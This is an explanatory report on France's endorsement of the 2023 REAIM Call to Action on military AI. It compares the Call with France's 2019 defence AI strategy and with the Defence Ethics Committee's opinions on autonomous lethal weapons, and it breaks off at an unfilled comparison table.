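# France's endorsement of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI

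## What did France endorse in The Hague in February 2023?

The Government of the Netherlands lists France among the 57 states and territories that endorsed the REAIM Call to Action, a text of 16 February 2023 on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, the name of a series of summits that began that week in The Hague. The Call has a preamble and 25 numbered paragraphs. It is not a treaty, and endorsing it created no legal duties.

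The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit on 15 and 16 February, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. Its *About REAIM 2023* says the summit aimed to move the subject up the political agenda, get a wide group of participants working on next steps and share knowledge. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the fullest outside account, describes about 25 public panels and, on the second day, a closed meeting of 80 states, many of which sent ministers. Russia was not invited to the summit.

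The Dutch accounts do not name France's representative, and France does not seem to have published a statement at the time explaining its endorsement. The nearest thing to an explanation is its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*. In it, France credited the REAIM process with advancing international understanding of the principles that would keep military AI within the law, but did not mention its 2023 endorsement.

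### Who is on the list

Published counts of the endorsers differ. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), told delegates in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the Call. The press probably took its figure from this speech. Lee's Reuters report of September 2024, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, still gave "around 60". The published list has 57 names, and Just Security gave the same number a month after the summit. The 57 are more accurately called "states and territories" than countries because they include Palestine.

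Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, makes a more serious error about China. It reports that around 60 nations "excluding China" endorsed the outcome of both the first and the second summit, which is true only of the second, in Seoul. China is on the Dutch list for the first summit, Lee counted it among the endorsers, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) records that China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text.

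France endorsed the Call to Action alongside every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, and every other European Union member except Austria, Hungary and Ireland. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the document. Israel is not among the endorsers either.

### What endorsement means in law

Endorsing a text of this kind is a political statement of support. It requires no parliamentary vote or ratification, and no court can enforce it. A state that ignores what it has endorsed damages its reputation, and other governments and campaigners can cite the text against it. RSIS treats endorsement of a later REAIM document as a "barometer" of how far states will support limits on military AI, and that description seems to fit the 2023 Call to Action as well. In its 2025 submission to the UN, France said that putting voluntary principles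 into practice is up to each state.

Binding law already applied to France before the Call and still does. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. France lists the law's cardinal principles as distinction (attackers must tell combatants from civilians), proportionality (expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage), military necessity, and precaution in attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. France says all of these rules apply in full to military AI.

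The Call to Action stresses in its preamble that armed forces should use AI in full accordance with their international legal obligations. This restates existing duties without creating new ones. The text does not mention humanitarian law or the legality review by name.

### What the verbs commit an endorser to

The preamble of the Call ends with an invitation to governments, industry, research institutions and others to "support the following". Sixteen paragraphs of shared views come next, then nine under the heading "Our call to action". Seven of the 25 paragraphs begin with the words "We recognise". The verbs are the best guide to what France took on, and they sort roughly like this:

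| What the endorsers do | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Promise something about their own conduct ("we will work to ensure", "we are committed to") | 6, 17 |
| State an aim ("strive to") | 11 |
| Set a standard without saying who must enforce it ("should") | 10, 13 |
| Recognise, note or stress a fact or a need | 1–5, 7–9, 12, 15 |
| Invite, encourage, welcome or support action, by themselves or by others | 14, 16, 18–25 |

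Paragraph 6 is the most important. In it, the endorsers note that AI can shape decisions and undertake to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when armed forces use it. Undertaking to work towards an outcome is weaker than undertaking to achieve it. The commitment also concerns who answers for a decision, which is not quite the same as who makes it. Paragraph 6 would not rule out a strike in which a machine picked the target and a commander was accountable.

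The other promise, in paragraph 17, is to continue the global dialogue on responsible military AI in an inclusive way, with companies, universities and civil society taking part. A government arguably keeps this promise if it continues to send delegations to such meetings. Paragraph 11 is close to a promise too. In it, the endorsers "strive to continue to engage" with the many parties involved in building and using these systems, but this describes only an effort, which a state can claim to have made.

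### The practical clauses

Several of the remaining paragraphs have practical content, even where they are weakly worded, and these are the ones worth comparing with a country's own policy.

Paragraphs 7 and 8 deal with risk. In paragraph 7, the endorsers recognise a need to assess the risks of different AI techniques, in different applications and military settings. Software that identifies targets needs more care than software that schedules lorry maintenance, but the text contains no scale for ranking such uses. Under paragraph 8, a force that adopts AI too slowly may find itself at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough research, testing and assurance may cause unintended harm. The text contains no test for telling "timely" adoption from "premature", so a ministry could cite paragraph 8 to justify either moving quickly or waiting. The only follow-up is that the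 endorsers see a need to exchange more lessons about reducing risk.

Paragraph 10 covers data, the topic the call treats in most detail. The endorsers affirm that the collection, use, sharing, archiving and deletion of data for AI systems should be consistent with international law and relevant national and regional rules. They also say that data protection and quality control should start in the early design phase and extend to training data, the examples from which a system learns. France explained in 2025 that this matters for an army because unrepresentative training data can produce a biased system, and an adversary who manages to alter the data can make the system give abnormal results, possibly on demand.

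Paragraphs 12 and 13 concern the people who operate the systems. In paragraph 12, the endorsers reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This may be a warning that a supervisor with only a few seconds to object is a weak safeguard, or an admission that oversight will sometimes be limited; it is unclear which. In paragraph 13, they state that military personnel who use AI should understand it well enough to know its limits, including possible bias in its data, and that this requires research, education and training on how far to rely on it.

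Paragraphs 14 and 18 are about sharing knowledge. In paragraph 14, the endorsers promote exchanges of good practice among states, so that each understands the others' national policies, and affirm that companies should share their good practice too. In paragraph 18, they invite states to build knowledge of military AI through research, courses and capacity-building, and encourage them to involve companies, universities and civil society. Neither paragraph specifies what a state should disclose, to whom or how often.

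Paragraph 19, a single sentence, invites states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. France was among both the states issuing the invitation and those receiving it. It had published a defence AI strategy in 2019, so on a literal reading it had met the request more than three years earlier. The paragraph does not specify what a national framework should contain.

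### What the Call leaves out

The Call does not define AI, the military domain or "responsible". The Dutch hosts seem to have known that these definitions still needed work, because on the same day the Government of the Netherlands announced a Global Commission whose tasks would include clarifying how to define AI in the military domain. The Call prohibits nothing and sets no deadline. Endorsers do not have to report on what they have done, and no body checks on them.

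The Call to Action does not contain the word "weapon". This is notable because for years most diplomatic argument about military AI had been about autonomous weapons. Wareham (2023), speaking for Human Rights Watch in *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, described these as weapons that would select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The main forum for the argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. A group of government experts has met under the treaty since 2016 and produced 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision, and by early 2023 it had made little progress towards new rules.

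At the same summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration, which was also non-binding but more specific than the Call to Action. According to Just Security, its 12 guidelines included legal reviews, built-in safeguards and senior officials' oversight of high-consequence applications such as weapons. The two documents do not refer to each other.

### The critics and the reply

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons objected at once. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) called both the American text and the Call "vague and incoherent", with no clear rules or limits on development or use. The campaign also complained that the organisers had released the Call at the closing ceremony, when participants could no longer engage with it. Three weeks later Wareham told the expert group in Geneva that the two texts accept the continued development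 of autonomous weapons if it complies with existing law, processes and ethical principles. She feared that they could encourage more investment in such weapons, and that voluntary measures suit governments that oppose new law but want to look active.

This slightly overstates the text of the Call, which does not mention autonomous weapons and so does not approve them. Still, paragraph 8 states that slow adoption brings a military disadvantage, and no paragraph names a kind of system that governments should not adopt, so her worry about the direction of the incentive has some basis in the wording.

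Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* argues that the problem is the word "responsible". If nobody defines it, each state can define it to fit what it already does, and a set of national declarations may then replace common binding rules. The same article contains some evidence against the second half of that argument. It reports that in March 2023 Portugal and Spain endorsed the Belén Communiqué, in which Latin American and Caribbean states had called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Both countries had endorsed the Call a month before. Endorsing the Call evidently did not stop them from supporting binding rules, though two countries are a small sample.

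The most useful criticism for judging France comes from Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. She thought the effort worthwhile but found nothing in the Call that anyone could track. She suggested that endorsers could have agreed to draw up national roadmaps and review progress at the second summit. She also thought it a mistake to treat all military AI alike, since rules for "killer robots" should differ from rules for logistics software. And she noted that companies and civil society groups, whose involvement the endorsers often stress, had no part in drafting the text. According to Just Security, the Dutch government had held exchanges with industry and an expert workshop beforehand, but this consultation fell well short of a share in the drafting.

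Defenders of the Call reply that it was meant to be broad. Most military uses of AI are not autonomous weapons. France itself said so in 2025, listing planning, intelligence, cyber defence, logistics and health among the other uses. An expert group on autonomous weapons is not the natural place to discuss most of these. Just Security concedes that the Call is "relatively unspecific" and cautious in its commitments, but credits the summit with opening the debate to these wider uses and with carrying the idea of responsible AI beyond the United States and NATO. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also credits such international initiatives with moving discussion beyond autonomous weapons. Hoekstra told the closing session that the work differed from traditional arms control and was much more about risk management. On that view, the lack of bans and inspections is not a failure,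 because the hosts were not attempting arms control.

The second argument in the Call's defence is that it brought in both the United States and China, which a stricter text might well not have done. That was unusual, but its value is harder to judge. In 2023 it was already unclear, according to Just Security, whether China would take any further part in shaping the idea, and China endorsed neither of the two later summit texts. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the third summit, told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even when nothing was binding. If that discomfort already existed in 2023, the list of endorsers is long in good part because the text required so little.

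## How does the Call compare with France's 2019 defence AI strategy?

France's defence AI strategy is much longer than the REAIM Call to Action and had a different purpose. The Call's endorsers wanted governments to discuss how to use military AI responsibly, while the French ministry wanted its forces to have AI soon, on terms that France controlled.

### How the strategy came about

Florence Parly (2019), France's armed forces minister, announced the policy in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, a speech at Saclay on 5 April 2019. Its three principles were respect for international law, sufficient human control and permanent command responsibility. She said France refused to leave life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. She also promised an ethics committee and a stricter review of new weapons' legality, on which programme managers, military staffs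 and lawyers would work together.

That month the ministry set up an AI Task Force to write up the policy in full. The task force delivered its report in July and the ministry then released a public version, according to sdquebec.ca's *Publication du rapport du ministère des Armées sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2019). The public version, the Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), is dated September and titled "Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence" in English. The ministry presents it as its AI strategy, so it is policy as well as expert advice.

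The strategy appeared three years and five months before the Call, so it cannot be a response to the invitation in paragraph 19 to develop national frameworks, and similarities between the two documents are not evidence that the Call changed French policy. The strategy may have influenced the Call. One of its action points was to promote the French approach in international debates, and in paragraph 5 of the Call the endorsers acknowledged existing national strategies. But the Dutch accounts of the summit do not mention the French strategy.

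Paragraph 19 also does not cover updating a framework. That was the more relevant question for France in 2023, because its strategy's staffing plan ran only to that year and its spending plan to 2025.

### What the ministry wanted

The aim throughout the strategy is operational superiority, which in practice means understanding a situation and deciding faster than the opponent. The Ministère des Armées set itself four guidelines:

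- keep France's freedom of action, and its ability to operate with allies;
- rely on AI that is trustworthy, controlled and responsible;
- keep systems resilient and capable of evolving;
- preserve a "sovereign core" of technology.

The last of these comes from a worry about dependence. American and Chinese companies dominate AI, and American companies dominate most of the cloud computing used to train it. The ministry argued that France could not accept depending on technology it did not control. For weapons in particular, it wanted to be able to audit the algorithms and their training data, and to modify them.

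The ministry planned to spend more than €700 million on AI equipment and early-stage research between 2019 and 2025, or a little over €100 million a year. It put the early-stage research at nearly €430 million, presumably within that total. It estimated that it would need about 80 AI specialists in 2020 and about 200 in 2023, including 130 at the DGA, the defence procurement agency. The ministry called its figures a first estimate in the strategy, although Parly had presented the 200 as a firm plan.

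Most of the strategy's seven priority fields are not weapons, and the ministry complained that "killer robots" had monopolised the ethical debate. In this respect the strategy anticipates the Call, which is just as broad. Here is how the two compare on the main points:

| Subject | The Call (2023) | The strategy (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Endorsers will "work to ensure" it (paragraph 6) | Commanders stay responsible for the use of weapons; no plans for fully autonomous systems |
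| Risk | A need to assess it (7) | Analysis from the design phase; stricter requirements for critical functions |
| Data | Lawful handling and quality control (10) | A plan to map, share and exploit the ministry's data |
| Training | Personnel should understand AI's limits (13) | Training before operational use, including practice with little AI |
| Standards | Respect for data standards (10) | An active part in writing civil and military standards |
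| Cooperation | All states, especially developing countries (15) | Chosen partners, in three circles |

### Who answers for a strike, and who decides

The strategy is firmer than the Call on weapons. In it, the Ministère des Armées committed to developing AI in a way that would "systematically" maintain the military command's responsibility for the use of weapons. This specifies who is responsible, without the Call's hedge about working towards an outcome. But paragraph 6 of the Call is broader because it applies to any military decision in which AI plays a part. It would cover an intelligence assessment that leads to an arrest, for example.

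The strategy's other commitment has no counterpart in the Call. The ministry wrote that France did not envisage developing fully autonomous systems that totally escape human control in defining and executing their mission. This is weaker than Parly's statement at Saclay that France would not deploy such weapons, because a government can change its plans. The exclusion is also narrow, since it covers only systems that escape human control completely. It would probably not cover a weapon that found and struck its own targets inside an area chosen by a commander. Like paragraph 6, the strategy therefore leaves unresolved the case in which a machine picks the target and a commander answers for the strike.

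The French government went further a few months later. Its *Consultation « Futurium » sur l’intelligence artificielle de la Commission européenne* (2019), a submission to the European Commission, called it essential that the final decision to use lethal force remain with human command. This specifies who decides, which neither the Call nor the strategy's commitment on command responsibility quite does, but it is not part of the strategy itself.

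### How the ministry planned to handle risk

The biggest practical difference between the two texts is on risk. In paragraph 7 of the Call, the endorsers recognise a need to assess it, whereas the Ministère des Armées had already described a procedure for doing so in its 2019 strategy.

The process starts in the design phase with a risk analysis that identifies the functions whose failure would matter most. The ministry uses this to set the "right level" of trust and robustness for each application, and then the requirements for developing the system, qualifying it and monitoring it in service. Before a system enters service, qualification checks that it meets the rules and the contract and is safe to operate. If a function is critical enough, the ministry may accept only certain AI techniques, or require a human to validate the results at certain processing steps. Systems bought abroad must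 meet comparable requirements. At Saclay, Parly illustrated the difference in stakes by contrasting a bad film recommendation, which spoils an evening, with an error in detecting an underwater mine.

The French government gave the Commission more detail, saying that evaluators need access to the algorithms and training data to look for hidden behaviour. It also recommended that, "at this stage", critical functions should not learn during a mission. Otherwise, the system in use would no longer be the one that was tested. Instead, the system would record data, engineers would use it for further training afterwards, and the new version would have to go through qualification again.

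The procedure has two weaknesses. The ministry assesses its own systems, and certification by a trusted outside body was only a possibility for later. More seriously, the ministry conceded that existing safety methods for critical software do not suit some kinds of AI, such as neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress. The procedure therefore relied partly on tests that did not yet exist. Even so, the strategy gives readers a basis for asking whether the ministry did a risk analysis for a given system, which paragraph 7 of the Call does not.

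Both texts warn against hesitation, though the ministry was blunter than paragraph 8 of the Call, writing that any failure to keep up would be irreversible. Both also warn against moving too fast. The ministry accepted that AI coped badly with unfamiliar environments and sometimes made gross errors, which was why most uses were still simple or non-critical. It was more specific than the Call about escalation, listing fear of a technological surprise and the temptation to strike first among the possible causes. But its remedy was mostly to acquire the technology quickly and carefully.

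### Data, training and standards

Paragraph 10 of the Call is mainly about handling data properly. The Ministère des Armées treated data as a strategic asset and mainly wanted to get more use out of it. A single Rafale fighter produces 40 terabytes an hour, and much of the ministry's data sat in silos. Its three-phase plan for 2018 to 2021 was to map the data, set rules for sharing and tracing them, and assign responsibilities. The ministry also promised strict compliance with data protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. One of its measures, recording data from a system's sensors, serves both purposes. The recordings can train the next version, and they also leave a trace if something goes wrong, without which it would be hard to hold anyone accountable as paragraph 6 envisages.

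The texts are closest on training. Under the 2019 strategy, personnel were to complete a training phase before using a system with AI functions in operations, and the ministry wanted all staff to know the technology's risks as well as its strengths, with particular attention to ethics. The strategy went further than paragraph 13 of the Call in that units were to practise regularly with systems in degraded mode, so that they could still carry out their missions with a minimum of AI. This reflected a concern that people lose skills they hand over to machines. Parly gave the example of French pilots, who still learn to fly by sight.

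The Call barely covers technical standards. In the 2019 strategy, the ministry wanted France to help write them, on subjects such as the robustness of algorithms and the preparation of training data. It openly acknowledged that standards help a country's companies to export. French industry may struggle to meet a standard that is too demanding, but one that is too lax does not distinguish good systems from bad ones.

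### Sharing and sovereignty

The two texts differ most clearly on cooperation. The Call encourages states to share good practices and lessons, and says in paragraph 15 that all states should benefit, especially developing countries. The Ministère des Armées chose its partners by what they could contribute. Its first circle consists of major European partners, with NATO as another preferred setting. The second consists of the United States, Australia and India, and the third includes Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, for projects as opportunities arise. The ministry proposed cooperation on subjects that would not cause France to lose skills or expose classified data, and it excluded combat robots and drones.

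The conflict is smaller than it looks, because paragraphs 14 and 18 concern practices and policies, which a state can share without handing over its algorithms. Paragraph 23, on companies, allows for national security and commercial secrets. France had already shared much of its policy by publishing the strategy. Paragraph 15 is harder to reconcile with the French text. Most of the countries in the three circles already have their own AI industries, and the ministry did not make helping countries without them one of its aims.

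### The "realistic" case against a ban

The strategy devotes one sentence to the ministry's argument against banning autonomous weapons. France defends a "realistic" position that such weapons do not exist today and that a preventive ban would not answer the legal and ethical challenges they raise. Parly had argued at Saclay that the same questions arise for every critical system, including driverless cars, and that prohibition does not solve them, so France should invest in making AI dependable.

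The government had a stronger reason to oppose a preventive ban on autonomous weapons. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it argued that the powers able to build these weapons would in all likelihood not ratify a ban, and it questioned the value of a norm shared only by the states least concerned. It also warned the Commission that careless talk of autonomous weapons could shut ordinary military AI out of European funding and put off private investors.

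The claim that the weapons do not exist is the weakest part of this argument. A preventive ban, by definition, covers something not yet in use. Human Rights Watch (2018) pointed out that states had already agreed one on blinding lasers, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum France prefers. In *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes*, two members of parliament, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), called a preventive ban futile because there was nothing yet to ban, but concluded that such weapons could appear in the medium term. If they are right, that is a reason to act soon. The strategy itself supports acting soon, because the ministry listed among the causes of escalation technical progress too fast for governments to agree confidence-building measures in arms control.

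The point about ratification is harder to dismiss. Human Rights Watch replied that a treaty stigmatises a weapon, which affects manufacturers, investors and even states that do not sign. That may be true, but the laser ban does not prove it. The laser ban shows that states can agree on a preventive ban within the convention, but not whether one would work without the main military powers.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Parly had said that fully autonomous weapons were of no operational interest to a state whose forces respect the law, so a ban on weapons that met her definition would not have deprived France of anything it wanted. The risk for France was that negotiators would adopt a broader definition that included partially autonomous weapons. Campaigners did want a broader definition, and Wareham's description of a weapon that selects and engages targets from sensor data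 would cover far more than the strategy excludes.

France and Germany instead backed a political declaration of general principles and further talks in Geneva. The French government hoped for an international position by the convention's review conference in 2021. The Call suits that preference well because it has broad support and contains no prohibitions. But a 2026 report from the Assemblée nationale found that the Geneva talks had clarified concepts and disagreements without opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Seven years is a long delay if the weapons could arrive in the medium term, as de Ganay and Gouttefarde thought. The report urged binding prohibitions and rules.

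## What do the defence ethics committee's opinions add to the Call?

The 2019 strategy ruled out fully autonomous weapons but did not settle how much autonomy short of that France would accept. Parly put this question to the Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense). Its opinions are far more detailed than the strategy or the Call, but they are only advisory, and France has not promised anyone that Parly or her successors will follow them.

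### Who sits on the committee and what it may do

Parly created the committee by ministerial order (Ministère des Armées, *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense*, 2019). She launched it on 10 January 2020, which the committee gives as its founding date. The minister appoints its 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once. The minister and three senior officials can refer questions to the committee, and it can choose its own subjects.

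The order bars the committee from dealing with questions directly linked to the conduct of operations, so it cannot check whether a unit in the field followed its advice. It meets in private, and the minister decides whether to publish its opinions. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025), the committee's chair, Bernard Pêcheur, told members of parliament that all seven of its opinions were public.

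The published membership only partly fulfils the 2019 strategy's promise of members from outside the ministry. The order reserves eight of the 18 seats for people proposed by the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA procurement agency and the ministry's secretary-general. On the 2025 membership list of the Comité d'éthique de la défense, six members are serving officers or DGA officials, and three have retired from senior military posts. The outsiders include a neurologist, a professor of management and a former head of the Crédit Mutuel banking group. Pêcheur comes from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The ministry's director of defence strategy was a member when the committee wrote about autonomous weapons in 2021.

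The committee's members know how weapons programmes work, and they may see classified information. But the committee is not an outside reviewer, and none of its members comes from a humanitarian organisation or from the campaign for a treaty.

In *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, the minister, Parly (2020), asked members to speak and think freely. She also hoped their work would help France respond to attacks on military AI, and she repeated her refusal of fully autonomous weapons. After that, the committee was unlikely to recommend them. That left it mainly to define such weapons and decide what France could accept short of them.

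### The 2021 opinion: two kinds of weapon

The committee set out its answer in the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), dated 29 April. It rests on two definitions:

- A fully autonomous lethal weapon (SALA) has programming that lets it change its own operating rules, particularly on engaging targets, beyond the limits first set. It can use that programming to compute a decision to act without command having assessed the situation.
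- A lethal weapon with autonomous functions (SALIA) carries out tasks that command assigns to it after assessing the situation, within limits of space and time and under conditions. These tasks may include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, hijacking and any surrender by command of its duties to assess the situation and to report.

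Suppose a drone has orders to destroy tanks in one valley until noon. If its program allows it to follow them into the next valley at one o'clock, it is a SALA. If it has to stay in the first valley and stop at noon, it is a SALIA, even if it selects each tank by itself.

Many systems fall into neither category. A sea mine that detects a warship is too simple to be a SALIA. The opinion did not cover remotely piloted weapons. It also excluded decision support systems, which inform a human decision and are not themselves lethal. It did cover cyber weapons that could kill, for example through an attack on a hospital.

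The Comité d'éthique de la défense gave four reasons for renouncing SALA:

- They would break the chain of command.
- They would violate the constitutional principle of the "necessary free disposal" of armed force, which means, roughly, that the president and government must always be able to direct it.
- They would offer no assurance of respect for international humanitarian law.
- They would offend against military ethics, which the committee summed up as honour, dignity, control of force and humanity.

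The constitutional reason is the most distinctively French and the least tested. Pêcheur told parliament that the constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, had recognised the principle in 2014 and 2015, when it considered limits on soldiers' civil rights and on their holding elected office. Applying the principle to machines seems to be the committee's own idea.

The humanitarian reason is easier to follow, but it may also count against SALIA. The committee described a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features, a dilemma that even soldiers do not always resolve the same way. The same dilemma would arise with a SALIA permitted to engage people, even within its limits. The committee relied on the commander's earlier assessment to deal with this, but a commander may not know who will appear.

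The defence ethics committee wanted France to refuse to make or export fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA), as well as to use them. It also wanted research to continue, partly because it thought it "not improbable" that a hostile state or terrorist group would use such weapons against France.

### The conditions for using the second kind

The committee saw a case for SALIA mainly because it expected forces to face very fast missiles, and swarms of small armed drones that human operators could not handle one by one. It also saw possible gains in accuracy, endurance and the protection of soldiers. It weighed these benefits against the risks of hacking, escalation and unclear responsibility, and the temptation to use force more readily when no French soldier is in danger.

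The opinion has six principles and 25 recommendations. The most concrete recommendations limit what a SALIA may do on a mission:

- Command must set the objective, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement for every mission. The weapon must have no ability to depart from them by itself.
- Only the chain of command may change the objectives during a mission or cancel it.
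- However urgent the situation, command must explicitly approve any new set of limits.
- One SALIA must not be able to give another a mission that exceeds the original limits without command's approval.

The committee asked for technical guarantees so as not to rely on good behaviour alone. These included tests of critical functions before and during service and, where appropriate, a way to switch the weapon off in an emergency. Its examples of control mechanisms included a permanent link to command, recall to base and self-destruction if the link failed.

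The committee was slightly more open to machine learning during a mission than the French government, which in 2019 had advised against letting critical functions learn at that stage. The committee asked for rules on when this would be acceptable, but noted that existing principles favoured doing the extra training after the mission.

None of this has an equivalent in the Call. The opinion is also firmer than the Call on human responsibility. In paragraph 6 of the Call, endorsers undertake to "work to ensure" it, while the Comité d'éthique de la défense made it a principle without exceptions, covering design, deployment and use. The committee reasoned that a machine does not really set its own rules, because people write its program, including any part that allows it to break those rules.

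The opinion also helps clarify paragraph 12 of the Call, where endorsers mention "human limitations" without giving examples. The committee gave several: operators' attention wanders, and they may trust the machine blindly or lose confidence in their own ability to take over. The committee concluded that one cannot treat a human as the last resort in every situation, which is a useful warning about any system whose main safeguard is a person who can stop it.

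### How the ministry responded

The ministry's public response was cautious. According to ActuIA, a publication on artificial intelligence, the ministry promised that Parly would comment on the use of these systems once her departments had studied the opinion carefully. It condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, which it described in almost the same words as the committee.

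She does not seem to have published that comment. The ministry therefore endorsed the part of the opinion that largely matched its existing policy and reserved its position on the new part, the conditions for SALIA. On this evidence, the requirement that command approve every new set of limits is still only the committee's advice.

### Does the line hold?

The distinction is open to the objection that, as written, it leaves room for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves within set limits. The committee lists engagement among the tasks that command may assign to a SALIA. It also discussed Phalanx, a close-range defence system on American warships that detects, classifies and engages threats without human intervention once it is in service.

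The committee excluded lethal initiatives that would lead a SALIA to change its operating domain. Summaries of the opinion tend to make it sound stricter. ActuIA reported that a SALIA could not take lethal initiatives without human control, and Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, described the French approach as leaving the final decision to engage with a human.

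The definition of a SALA affects which weapons France's refusal covers. De Ganay and Gouttefarde's 2020 report defined it as a weapon that can choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment. Under that definition, many of the committee's SALIA would be SALA, and France's refusal would cover them.

The committee did not deny that its line allows such weapons. It considered whether targeting and opening fire are special functions that a machine should never have, and declined to rule them out in advance. It said those responsible should ask, for each function, whether and on what grounds they can accept giving it to the machine, and then analyse the risks. The committee also admitted that a commander might, in exceptional cases, see an advantage in letting a weapon exceed its specification. It therefore wanted the boundary to rest on technical or organisational guarantees as well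 as on proper use.

Pribetich, who was arguing for a binding treaty, found the criterion too formal. He thought states could get around it by building weapons as close to the line as possible and keeping the ability to increase the weapons' autonomy quickly. He expected states to increase it in wartime. He preferred to ask whether human control is real, though he conceded that negotiators have not yet defined "meaningful human control" well enough.

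The committee's admission about commanders gives his argument some support. Technical guarantees are a reasonable answer only if they are hard to remove, and outsiders have no way to inspect them. Guarantees would also leave another gap, because the committee required limits of space and time but set no maximum for either. A ship defending itself against missiles for ten minutes has a limited mission, but arguably so does a drone hunting people across a city for a week. The committee thought the public might accept a response to an attack more easily than a targeted killing, but it made no rule based on that distinction.

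### The 2025 opinion: everything else

The 2021 opinion left out most of what the Call covers. The Comité d'éthique de la défense first went beyond weapons in its *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022), on soldiers' digital tools. In that opinion, the committee advised commanders to decide how much human error they would accept when a soldier's judgement contradicts the system.

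In January 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee addressed military AI as a whole in its *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*, which contains nine principles and 12 guidelines. The French original calls the guidelines "recommandations", so they have no more force than the committee's 2021 recommendations. The opinion came nearly two years after France endorsed the Call but does not mention REAIM. The committee placed its work in the context of France's own AI strategies, so there is no evidence that the Call prompted the opinion.

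The opinion is most useful where the Call is vague. Paragraph 8 of the Call mentions testing and assurance but doesn't specify what a ministry should test. The Defence Ethics Committee wanted each system to have clearly defined uses, to be tested and approved for those uses, and to be checked again when the system or its application changes. It also wanted testers to ask whether the results match the system's purpose, whether the people involved can understand how the system reached them, and whether the system copes with attacks, misuse and unfamiliar data.

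The committee asked for a full legality review whenever the ministry develops AI or integrates it into a system that its forces use, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. Such reviews could cover software that is not itself a weapon. The committee also argued that AI is not a weapon and so cannot be an unlawful weapon that a treaty might prohibit. This is true, but it does not address the position of campaigners, who want to ban certain weapons that contain AI rather than the technology itself. The committee accepted that the law of armed conflict may already forbid some uses of AI.

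The opinion extends responsibility well beyond the commander. The committee wanted clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, and defined duties for manufacturers, programmers and the annotators who label training data. It also wanted operators and commanders to keep the right to decide differently from the system's result. It said their doubts should count as legitimate, and that a commander who has doubts should check "whenever possible".

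A commander's right to disagree with a decision support tool is worth having, but using it takes time, which fast combat may not allow. The committee itself wanted these tools to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when a commander is overloaded, which is when the commander is least able to disagree.

### What the committee wanted to leave open

The 2025 opinion is permissive in several places, including on research. The committee wanted ethical reflection to guide research, but it also wanted research programmes to remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions", because France needs to know what an enemy could use even if its own forces could not use it. In 2021 the committee had put more weight on controls to stop research from gradually leading to weapons beyond human control.

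The committee also wanted commanders to be able to raise or lower the level of automation according to circumstances, for instance during a mass attack. Its list of possible uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting" and "combat decision support, or even combat decision-making", which suggests that it expected machines to do more than advise. But it insisted that humans must still evaluate risks and accept or refuse them.

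The committee also worried about European regulation. It agreed with the EU's AI Act that military systems should be excluded, but feared that the 257-page regulation would hold back European research and leave French forces dependent on AI developed elsewhere. It also warned that civilian rules for personnel, finance or logistics software could hinder operations, so it partly wanted to limit the rules for these everyday uses.

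### One system under both texts

DeMAIA illustrates the difference for a crew. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, presented the system at the Eurosatory arms fair in 2024. Crews of the Griffon, an armoured troop carrier, have trouble following the images from six cameras. According to the Defence Ethics Committee, DeMAIA detects equipment or people up to three kilometres from the sensors, even at the edge of a forest, and marks them on the screen with a red rectangle.

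The system helps a crew look but does not fire, so under the 2021 opinion it would be decision support, neither a SALA nor a SALIA. It could still contribute to a mistake. A crew might treat a marked person as an enemy, although the committee describes only detection, not telling combatants from civilians. The crew might also stop watching the parts of the picture without rectangles.

Paragraphs 12 and 13 of the Call both apply. Here is what they ask for, next to what the 2025 opinion would require for DeMAIA:

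| Subject | The Call | The 2025 opinion |
|---|---|---|
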